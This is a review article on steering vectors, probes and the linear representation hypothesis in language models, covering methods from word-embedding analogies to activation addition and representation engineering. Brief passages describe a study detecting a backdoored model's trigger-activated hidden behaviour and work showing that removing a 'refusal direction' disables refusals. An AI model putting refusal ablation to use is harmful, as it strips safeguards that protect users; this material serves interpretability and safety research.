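# Linear directions for style and persona in language models, from steering vectors to sparse autoencoders

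## Activations, directions, probes and interventions

A large language model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and uses them to compute what comes next. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own while it runs. This changes the tone, sentiment or apparent character of the text without retraining the model or changing the prompt. Representation engineering is the wider practice of reading and changing a model's behaviour through the internal states that represent whole concepts. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field, drawing on more than 130 papers.

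Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, asked a modified version of Meta's Llama 3 to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s. Without steering, the model wrote about bacon and toast, children rushing off to school, a father commuting to his office in a suit and tie, spaghetti for dinner and *The Cosby Show* on television. The researchers then repeated the request and added a vector for joy, computed from Reddit comments. The new answer began "The 1980s! A time of big hair, neon colors, and lots of fun!" and described the family going to the park, playing games and enjoying the sunshine, with no mention of school or the office.

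Two years earlier, in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) asked an older model, Alpaca-7B, nearly the same question while applying a positive-sentiment vector computed from restaurant reviews. The family in that answer also had a lovely day, but most of the text is about food: a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a dinner with a great variety of flavours. The vector made the text positive, as intended, but also pushed it toward food. This leaves open whether the vector is the model's own representation of positivity or merely correlates with it and happens to push the text the right way.

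### From prompt to output

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In Alpaca-7B, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between vectors, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each vector separately.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each of the two parts reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in without overwriting the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the vector from the initial lookup plus everything the layers have added. An activation here means the value of this running total at one layer for one token.

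To predict the next token, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Each token has an output vector, and the model computes the token's score, called a logit, by multiplying that vector with the final state entry by entry and summing the results. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes this step. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, and the model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

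This design makes steering possible. Every layer already adds a vector to the stream, so a researcher can add one in the same way. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. The individual entries of the vector have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. That is a good reason to look for concepts in directions through the space rather than in individual entries.

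If a researcher added a vector after the model's last layer, they could calculate its effect directly. Ignoring a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the logit of "great" would rise by the dot product of the added vector and the output vector for "great". Steering usually happens earlier in the model. Konen and colleagues steered at layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca-7B, and Diallo and colleagues at all layers of their model. Later layers then process the altered state, so researchers have to run the model to find the effect because they can't calculate it from the vector alone.

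### Directions in two dimensions

In a simplified example with two entries instead of 4,096, the activation is h = (1, 4), and someone claims that the vector v = (2, 0) represents positive sentiment.

The dot product of h and v is 1 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 2. It depends on the length of v, which is irrelevant for many purposes. A direction is a vector considered without its length. Dividing the dot product by the length of v, which is 2, gives the projection of h on v's direction. The projection is 1, which is how far h extends along the line containing v. Dividing the projection by the length of h, √17 or about 4.12, gives the cosine similarity, about 0.24. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones.

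Now steer. The researcher picks a steering strength, say 1.5, multiplies v by it, and adds the result:

h + 1.5v = (1, 4) + (3, 0) = (4, 4)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Dot product with v | 2 | 8 |
| Projection on v's direction | 1 | 4 |
| Cosine similarity with v | 0.24 | 0.71 |

The projection rises by 3, which is the strength times the length of v. The vector (4, 0) at strength 0.75 would have the same effect, so we can't tell from strengths of 1.5 in one paper and 0.2 in another which paper steered more strongly. The second entry stays at 4 because steering doesn't change anything perpendicular to v at the layer where it is applied, although it can in later layers.

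Too large a push takes the activation somewhere the rest of the model cannot cope with. Konen and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B to review a pair of headphones. At strengths up to 1.2 the review stayed fluent, and at 1.9 it consisted of the word "great" over and over. (Their appendix labels this series as steering towards negative sentiment, presumably by mistake.)

We can also subtract the part of h that lies along v, which leaves (0, 4). This is called ablation, and it shows how the model behaves without the direction.

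According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent concepts such as positive sentiment as directions, but the arithmetic above doesn't guarantee this. To find v, researchers can average activations over labelled texts, or take candidate directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many reusable parts.

### Reading and writing

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so the model's output is the same whether or not anyone runs the probe. A linear probe computes the dot product of an activation and a direction, and classifies the concept as present if the result is above a threshold. An intervention changes the activation, and the model continues its computation from the changed state.

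The same v can serve as both a probe and a steering vector, but its projection can't then show whether the steering worked. Adding a vector always raises the projection on that vector, even if v is made of random numbers. In the example, a threshold of 2 on the projection would classify the unsteered activation, at 1, as "not positive" and the steered one, at 4, as "positive". Evidence that the steering worked has to come from the text the model then writes.

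Researchers mostly grade probes by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUC). The curve plots the share of texts with the concept that the probe flags against the share of texts without it that the probe flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The AUROC is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Suppose three positive reviews score 4, 3 and 1, and two negative ones score 2 and 0. The probe orders five of the six possible pairs correctly (it fails on 1 against 2), so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the texts, so neither the length of v nor the choice of threshold affects it.

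Probes for style can reach a very high AUROC. On restaurant reviews, Konen and colleagues got at least 0.97 from the third layer of Alpaca-7B onwards, and nearly 1 at layers 18 to 20. As they note, this does not show that the vectors can steer the model, which they tested separately. A probe can also get a high AUROC by detecting something that only correlates with the style in the texts used. If happy customers mention dessert more often than angry ones, a probe that detects mentions of dessert will do fairly well as a sentiment probe.

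### Three questions in one word

Papers on this subject often call a direction "causal", or say that they have verified it causally. The word can run together the answers to three separate questions:

1. Does the direction detect the concept?
2. Does moving activations along it change the output as intended?
3. Does the model itself use the direction in ordinary operation, when nobody is steering?

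A direction in a model's activations detects a trait, such as formality, if a probe can read the trait from it. It controls the trait if changing the activations along it changes the trait in the output. The model uses the direction if it ordinarily relies on it to produce the trait. A direction can detect a trait without controlling it, and can do both without being used. For example, in a house in winter, the kitchen light may be on most evenings when the kitchen is warm, because people are at home. The light is a reliable sign of warmth, but switching it on doesn't heat the room. The oven is also on most evenings, and turning it up and opening its door would heat the room, but the door is normally shut and the heat comes from the radiator. To test whether the house uses the oven for heating, one can leave it off for an evening and check whether the kitchen gets colder. The equivalent test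 for a direction is to remove it from the activations and check whether the trait weakens.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment with classifiers trained not to use a certain concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's task, a probe for it scored around 50%, which is chance. As the researchers strengthened the correlation in the data, the classifier still did not use the concept, but the probe's accuracy rose because the probe was using the feature for the main task.

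*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a 2024 study of a model with a hidden bad behaviour. A trigger, such as the year 2024 in the prompt, would set off the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues, who ran the study, built a detector direction from questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?", each answered once with yes and once with no. The direction detected triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. Their explanation is that triggered and untriggered activations form two clusters so far apart that many directions separate them. Success with one direction is therefore little evidence of which, if any, the model uses, though that may not matter for a safety alarm.

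Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asked whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in it, and noted that early work had largely assumed that it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, followed by interventions or other probing methods. However, an intervention can test whether changing a representation controls the model's output or whether the model itself uses that representation, and the terminology does not clearly distinguish the two. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) reserves "causal" for probes that try to uncover how a model encodes and uses a property. Wehner and colleagues list "causally verifiable interpretability" among the advantages of representation engineering, meaning that if steering changes the output as expected, researchers can be more confident that they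 have found the right representation.

Barez and colleagues take successful steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but warn that the added vector may affect several features at once, or produce the desired output through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Ablating the direction during an ordinary run is a closer test of whether the model uses it. However, if another part of the model can compensate, the output may stay the same even when the model normally relies on that direction.

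### What counts as style, and as persona

Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said, apart from its content, and they include emotion, sentiment, politeness, formality and persona among its attributes. Persona needs to be defined more narrowly, as the character that a model presents, described by traits that persist across topics. A single paragraph can be cheerful in style, but a model with a cheerful persona has to stay cheerful when the topic changes.

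Style and persona are harder to measure than topic. Readers can check whether steering has made a model talk about baseball by looking for words like "pitcher" and "inning", and two readers will hardly ever disagree. Joy has no such word list, and it comes in degrees. Diallo and colleagues had ten people rate each text and computed the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings have little in common. For single raters, it was between 0.24 and 0.43 for five of the six emotions and 0.05 for surprise. Averaging over ten raters raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87 for the same five, but most steering papers rely on automatic classifiers instead of a panel that size. The classifier in this study had a reported accuracy of 66% on a test where guessing would get about 14%.

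The outputs also separate style from content less cleanly than the definition does. Diallo and colleagues compare style to a light filter over unchanged facts. In their example, the joyful version of the 1980s replaces school and work with a day at the park, and the version they steered towards anger has a mother who cannot afford a washing machine and children in hand-me-downs. A rater who finds that text angrier may be responding to the poverty rather than the phrasing.

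Persona is also harder to test, because no single answer can show it. Diallo and colleagues used 19 prompts with one reply each, which is a reasonable way to test tone. A test of persona would need to find the same trait across unrelated subjects and over many turns, including turns where the user gives the model strong reason to drop it.

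## The claim that concepts are stored as linear directions

The idea behind steering first came from work on single words. A word embedding is a table with one vector per word, which a simple network learns from large amounts of text. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that the difference between two words' vectors often matches a relation between the words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" is therefore roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so one vector can represent the change from male to female.

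In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs such as "she" and "he" to compute a gender direction in word embeddings. They measured how far the words for various jobs lay along this direction, then removed the gender component from words that should be gender-neutral. This removal was an early use of ablation. A year later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing that unit's value. This "sentiment neuron" is also a direction, which lies along a single axis of the space.

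The linear representation hypothesis became popular with *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

The early evidence was more mixed than the queen example suggests. The usual test consists of questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" The answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with b − a + c, excluding the three words in the question. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) reports that embeddings trained with GloVe, a popular method, scored 80.4% on the standard Google test but 28.5% on a new test with 99,200 questions in 40 categories. Lee and colleagues cite the same gap,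 with 75% for GloVe on the easier kind of test.

This is partly because more than half of the Google test's questions about meaning concern countries and their capitals, which suit the method. With a second type of embedding, Gladkova and colleagues got 77% on capitals, 25% on male and female pairs such as "actor" and "actress", and 0% on animals and their homes. They note that a low score may mean that the vectors lack the information, or only that a constant offset is the wrong way to extract it.

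### Fitting in more concepts than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. People can name far more concepts than that, so if each has its own direction in the model, most of them can't be exactly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposes that the directions are almost perpendicular instead, at the cost of some interference between concepts. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, write the idea as a sum:

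h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here h is the activation, b is a fixed offset, each W is the direction of one concept, and each x is how strongly that concept is present. For any text, most x's are zero.

The smallest example has three concepts, A, B and C, in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, we take the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction.

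| Concepts present | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Neural networks contain components that set negative numbers to zero. After that step, the first row is correct, with A at 1 and the others at 0. In the second row, A and B partly cancel, leaving each at half its true strength. So this arrangement works well only if concepts rarely occur together.

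Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. In n dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is 0 on average and typically differs from 0 by about 1/√n. For 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. We could draw 20,000 directions at random and expect no two of them to have a cosine similarity above 0.1 or below −0.1. If we raised the limit to 0.2, we could draw more than 10¹⁷.

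The interference also adds up slowly. If 100 other concepts are present at strength 1 in random directions, together they typically shift the reading of any one concept by about 10/64, or 0.16, which is small next to a true reading of 1. If 4,096 are present, the interference is as large as the signal.

Superposition is also a reason to expect side effects from steering. A steering vector for joy would have a small component along thousands of other directions, and a large steering strength would amplify all of those components.

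### Some concepts, or all of them

Lee and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with distinguishing two versions of the claim. The strong version is that models represent all their features as linear directions, and the weak version is that they represent some features that way.

Sentiment is a good case for the weak claim. Tigges and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with positive text towards one end and negative text towards the other. When they ablated that direction while a model classified sentences from film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Because the experiment didn't involve steering, this is evidence about whether the model itself uses the direction. The model kept about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy, so it doesn't rely on this direction alone to handle sentiment.

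Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues of traits closer to persona: hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Both probing and steering worked best at the fifteenth layer of a 28-layer model.

A linear probe can also fail because it was trained to detect the wrong concept, even if the model stores the relevant information linearly. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to read the state of the board from the model's activations. According to Lee and colleagues, probes for black against white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" against "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99% at the fourth layer.

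Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" and "yours" into black and white. But the "mine" direction corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so it can't separate black from white over a whole game. If Nanda and colleagues had probed only for colour, they could easily have concluded that the model stored the board non-linearly. The same could happen with style. If a probe for "formal" performs poorly, it may only be because the model represents something close to formality instead, such as whether the writer knows the reader.

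The strong claim has counterexamples. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. A circle fits because Monday follows Sunday, but no single direction can capture it. Suppose the seven days sit evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The step from Monday to Tuesday is then the vector (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same vector to Thursday gives a point well outside the circle, at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday, so we move backwards instead of forward to Friday. To move every day forward by one, we would have to rotate the activation within the plane of the circle.

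Whether this refutes the strong claim depends on what "linear" means. Yao and colleagues point out that the circle lies in a flat, two-dimensional part of the space, and count such a plane as a two-dimensional linear feature. On that definition the days of the week are not a counterexample, although a single steering vector still isn't enough for them. Lee and colleagues also list cases that this reply doesn't obviously cover, such as a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers, and language models that place numbers on a spiral when adding.

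Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied when linearity appears. For relations such as that between a country and its capital, they tested whether one linear map could turn the model's activation for the subject into its activation for the object. This is a looser sense of linear than adding a vector, because a map can also stretch and rotate. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, the map tended to work for pairs that often occur together in the training data, like countries and capitals, and to fail for rarer ones, like companies and their chief executives. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found that models learn both of these relations well, so when the map fails, it doesn't mean the model lacks the knowledge. The link with frequency is only a correlation so far, so frequency may not be the cause, but it is one of the few proposals that predict in advance where linearity will fail.

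### Three forms of the claim, and the inner product that joins them

So far "linear" has covered offsets between words, probes and steering. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated these and then proved how they are connected. They distinguish three forms:

- **Subspace:** the differences between matched pairs, such as "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman", all point the same way.
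- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read how likely the concept is.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

The first form leads to the second in one step. Let λ be the model's activation after the last layer and γ the output vector of a token. The softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to the power λ · γ, so when we compare two tokens, everything else cancels:

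log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

If all the male-to-female differences point along one direction g, the right-hand side is a positive multiple of λ · g. So g works as a probe for whether the next word will be the female one.

Intervention is harder because it should leave other concepts unchanged. Adding a vector s to λ changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by a positive multiple of s · g, so s · g should be positive. But s should not affect capitalization, so if k is the direction from "king" to "King", s · k should be 0. Suppose that g = (1, 0) and k = (1, 1). Steering with g would raise the odds of "King" against "king" as well as those of "queen" against "king", because g · k = 1. The vector s = (1, −1) avoids this, since s · g = 1 and s · k = 0. This steering vector is 45 degrees from g, the probe for the same concept.

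Park and colleagues connect the two by replacing the ordinary dot product with a more general inner product, g · Mk, which multiplies one of the vectors by a matrix M first. They call an inner product causal if it makes g and k perpendicular, so that g · Mk = 0, whenever they represent concepts that can vary independently, like gender and capitalisation. The steering vector is then Mg. Adding it leaves capitalisation unchanged, because Mg · k is also 0, and raises gender, because Mg · g is positive for every inner product. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) meets the condition and turns g = (1, 0) into (1, −1), the vector we found above.

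There is no special reason to prefer the ordinary dot product here, because training at this last step depends only on the products λ · γ. If we stretched every output vector tenfold along some axis and shrank every final activation tenfold along the same axis, all the predictions would stay the same, but the angles between concepts would change.

To find M for a real model, Park and colleagues assume that knowing a random vocabulary word's value on one concept barely helps predict its value on a separable one. Knowing that the word is French, for example, barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. They therefore set M to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which anyone with the model's weights can compute.

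"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested the claim on Meta's LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capitals of countries and translations between languages. For each concept, the researchers averaged the differences between the paired words' vectors, leaving out one pair, and checked whether the difference for that pair pointed the same way. The pairs aligned clearly better than random pairs of words for every concept except the relation of a thing to its part.

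The two studies used different models and different standards of success, so this result is hard to compare with the much lower 28.5%, even though 22 of the concepts come from the test set that Gladkova and colleagues built. Gladkova and colleagues required the right word out of a vocabulary of about 300,000, while Park and colleagues required only better alignment than chance. A direction can align better than chance and still be too imprecise to get "queen" from "king".

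To test intervention, they gave the model contexts such as "Long live the" and added the male-to-female vector. At a strength of 0.2, "queen" became the most likely next word, and at 0.4, "king" had dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" stayed about the same. The rise of "queen" is weaker confirmation than it looks, because once the pair aligned, adding the vector had to raise the odds of "queen" against "king". Per unit of strength, those log-odds change by Mg · (γ("queen") − γ("king")), which is the quantity the alignment test measures, except that the test leaves the pair out of the average.

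### How far the proof reaches

Most of the 27 concepts came out nearly perpendicular to one another under the new inner product, as the theory predicts for concepts that vary freely, but almost any set of directions would do the same. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found this perpendicularity almost everywhere, even where it should not occur. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero. A random vector would probably also have matched half of the steering result by leaving capital letters unchanged, although it wouldn't have produced "queen".

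The overlaps between directions are more informative than the right angles. The directions for the ten verb concepts overlapped, as did those for the four language pairs, though some of this overlap comes from how the directions were built. The French-to-German and French-to-Spanish directions, for example, both subtract vectors for French words.

A bigger limit for steering is that the proof covers only the last layer. It relies on the softmax formula, which applies to the activation just before the model scores its tokens, and Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers. Steering usually adds a vector at an earlier layer, and the proof does not show how the remaining layers process it.

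The theory also defines concepts through pairs of single tokens. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that many concepts have no such pairs. For example, "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single word in it expresses the untruth. Pairs can also be ambiguous. The change from "king" to "queen" could represent male to female, words starting with k to words starting with q, or one rank down in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs helps with the ambiguity, since pairs such as "man" and "woman" differ in gender but not in card rank. It doesn't help with sarcasm or a warm tone, which can run through a whole paragraph without depending on any one word.

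There is also a theory of why linear directions should arise in the first place. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, studied a simplified setting in which a text settles some yes-or-no concepts, leaves others open, and the next token settles them all. They give two reasons why training would line up the differences for each concept:

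1. Suppose that the text leaves gender open, and that the odds of male against female don't depend on the other concepts. A model with the correct probabilities must then give the same log-odds for "queen" against "king" as for "woman" against "man". The formula above turns log-odds into dot products with the difference vectors, so the two differences must agree, at least in the part of the space that such texts span.
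2. If the text does settle gender, the wrong word should have a probability of zero, which the softmax can approach but never reach. Training therefore keeps pushing the two options apart. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this problem with the text's own vectors held fixed, gradient descent turns the difference vectors for all pairs towards the same direction.

Neither argument depends on the details of the transformer, so linearity may be a general result of learning to predict the next token. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem from 2024. Under certain conditions, if two models assign the same probabilities to all texts, either both have such linear properties or neither does. Linearity would then not depend on the accidents of one training run, though no two separately trained models match this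 exactly in practice.

The theory of Jiang and colleagues, like that of Park and colleagues, is limited to the last layer. But Lee and colleagues note that studies repeatedly find the clearest probes and the most effective steering in the middle layers, and that the non-linear exceptions are most common in the last layer. They list this mismatch as an open problem. Until someone solves it, steering in the middle layers has to be justified by experimental results, because the proofs don't cover those layers.

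### A version of the claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues argue that the question "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no good answer as it stands. Counterexamples can't refute the weak claim that some features are linear, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues propose that a testable claim must name the model, the layer, the feature and the set of texts. The claim then holds if a linear probe predicts the feature from the activations on those texts with an error below a stated tolerance.

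The evidence above supports them on this point. In Othello-GPT the answer changed with the definition of the feature, and for GloVe it changed with the test set. Their complaint about the weak claim is a little unfair, since one good example is enough to show that some features are linear. But the weak claim can't be used to predict whether another feature is linear. Knowing that sentiment is linear in GPT-2 doesn't help a researcher steer a model towards politeness, yet many papers cite the hypothesis as if it did.

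A drawback of the proposal is that each new model makes the old results obsolete, because every claim concerns one feature at one layer of one model. Lee and colleagues accept that evidence from one model doesn't guarantee anything about another. Researchers would still want general rules that predict which claims will hold, and the result about frequency in the training data is a rare example of such a rule. The tolerance also matters a great deal, because a generous one would let a probe that detects mentions of dessert pass as a sentiment probe on restaurant reviews.

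Yao and colleagues think a claim must also state which changes to the activations change only how they are described. Their example comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction for refusing requests. In one experiment, Arditi and colleagues added the vector at its full length. In another, they removed everything along its direction, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. Both experiments worked, but the first is evidence about a vector with a definite length and the second is evidence about a line through the space. Arditi and colleagues report them together as evidence for a single refusal direction.

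Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a feature is linearly readable from whether the model uses it. To show that the model uses a feature, they require that a specified intervention on the activation produces the matching change in the output. This test is too lenient if the intervention is steering, because the oven in the earlier example would pass. Their definition leaves the choice of intervention open, so a researcher could use ablation instead, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment. Researchers who claim that a model uses a direction should therefore state which intervention supports the claim.

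## How a direction is computed from text

Most later work on style and persona builds on methods for finding directions that six papers introduced between 2019 and 2023. The first two papers use gradient descent, the same procedure that trains models, to search for a useful change to the activations. The other four run the model on contrasting texts and compute a direction from the activations.

### Searching by gradient descent

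In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They paired it with an attribute model, which estimates how likely a text is to have some attribute. For topics such as space or religion, the attribute model was a list of words, and its score was the total probability GPT-2 gave those words as the next token. For sentiment, it was a small classifier that read GPT-2's activations.

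As GPT-2 writes, it stores vectors for the earlier tokens, which the attention part of each layer looks up. Call everything in this store H. Before each new token, the method computes the gradient g, which is the direction in which a small change to H raises the attribute's log-probability fastest. It then moves H a step that way:

H ← H + α g / ‖g‖^γ

Here α is the step size, ‖g‖ is the length of g, and γ sets how much that length affects the step. The researchers took three to ten steps per token. They also added a term that keeps the predictions close to GPT-2's usual ones, because text optimised only for the attribute soon becomes unnatural.

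Human raters judged 11% of the unsteered passages to be on topic and 47% of the steered ones. For sentiment, steering raised the success rate from 19% to 40%, but average fluency fell from 3.5 to 2.8 on a five-point scale. A simpler method, sampling several passages from the unsteered model and keeping the one with the best attribute score, succeeded 42% of the time with no loss of fluency. Combining the two methods raised the success rate to 74%.

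Steering for sentiment also changed what the text was about. When the researchers steered a passage beginning "The chicken" towards negative sentiment, GPT-2 generated text about chickenpox and a bad flu season. Because the method computes a new gradient for every token, it doesn't produce a direction for negativity that anyone could inspect or reuse.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, searched for a single fixed vector instead. They chose a target sentence x, started from a random vector z, and adjusted z by gradient descent until adding it to the activations made the sentence as likely as possible:

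z = the vector that maximises log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, z) + …

The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 768 entries per activation. Given only a start marker and the vector, it could reproduce sentences of up to 128 tokens. The researchers scored the copies with BLEU, which measures the runs of words they share with the originals on a scale from 0 to 100. Copies scored 99 or more when the vector was added at the sixth or seventh layer, 34 when it was added to the initial embeddings, and 7 when it was added just before the model computes its vocabulary scores.

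A vector that makes GPT-2 recite one sentence shows how much a single addition can control, but it doesn't represent a concept. To get a vector for sentiment, Subramani and colleagues computed vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding 1.5 times the result to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" gave "the desserts were very tasty". When they steered from positive to negative, "the taste is excellent!" became a garbled line that repeated the word "bitter" at a strength of 1.5, and "the taste is unpleasant" at a strength of 2. The sentiment vector is already a mean difference, but each sentence's vector had to be optimised with its own run of gradient descent.

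### Subtracting one prompt from another

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, removed the search. Their method, Activation Addition, needs only two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate":

1. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the second set from the first: v = h("Love") − h("Hate").
3. Run the model on the user's prompt, and add c · v to its activations at the same layer, where c is the steering strength.

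With this vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of outputs containing words about weddings to over 90%, from about 2% without it. In a later revision of the paper, the researchers had Meta's Llama 3 continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Steering raised the success rate from 42% to 67% for turning negative reviews positive, and from 14% to 27% for the reverse.

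A single pair is ambiguous, as "king" and "queen" were. "Love" and "Hate" also differ in spelling and in the phrases they usually appear in, and all of these differences go into the vector. Another pair was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The method subtracts activations position by position, so if each word is one token, the extra "do not" in the second prompt shifts the later words by two positions. At the fourth position, the method subtracts the activation for "talk" from the activation for "weddings". The resulting vector made GPT-2-XL talk about weddings, but it is hard to say which concept it represents.

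Turner and colleagues report that they tried various pairs until they found ones that worked, and that their examples show the best of three outputs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) object that this method doesn't work consistently across behaviours and is sensitive to the choice of prompts.

### Probes for the place, averages for the direction

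Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used hundreds of labelled examples to make models more truthful. They worked on attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream. The examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with true and false answers to each.

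They first trained a linear probe on every head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best reached 83%. They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in the main setting, by changing each head's output x:

x ← x + α σ θ

Here θ is the truthful direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the steering strength. Each head's shift is constant, so together the shifts are equivalent to adding one fixed vector per layer to the residual stream.

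The researchers compared two choices for θ, the probe's own direction and the vector from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. They scored each by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, since a model that always replies "I have no comment" is perfectly truthful but uninformative. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probes' directions and 42.3% with the differences between averages. The probes helped to find the right heads, but their directions were worse for steering than the differences between averages. The researchers therefore used the latter in all their other experiments, including the best-known one, in which Alpaca's score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

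In a comparison with limited data, LLaMA-7B scored 43.5% with steering, 49.5% with worked examples in the prompt, and 51.4% with both. Li and colleagues also trained a second probe on the best head, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first probe's direction. It still beat chance, so one direction doesn't hold all the information about truth, even within a single head.

### Representation engineering

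Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave the field its name and a research programme in *Representation Engineering*. Most interpretability research at the time was what they call bottom-up, which means it tried to explain a model's behaviour by tracing connections between neurons, or small circuits of them. They proposed to work top-down, starting from a concept such as honesty and looking for the pattern across many activations that represents it. They borrowed the contrast from neuroscience, where one school explains thought through connections between individual neurons and another through the joint activity of large populations.

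Zou and colleagues divide the programme into reading, which means finding a direction that predicts a concept from the activations, and control, which means changing the activations to change the behaviour. They warn that a method that works well for reading may not work well for control, and they trust a reading method more if its directions also allow control.

To read a concept, "Representation Engineering" puts each text into a template that asks about it, such as "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", and records the activation at the last token. For what the paper calls functions, such as honesty, it gives the model two opposite instructions, for example to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, each followed by the same statement. It then subtracts the activations in pairs and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences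 vary most. The paper calls this direction a reading vector and scores new texts by the dot product of their activations with it.

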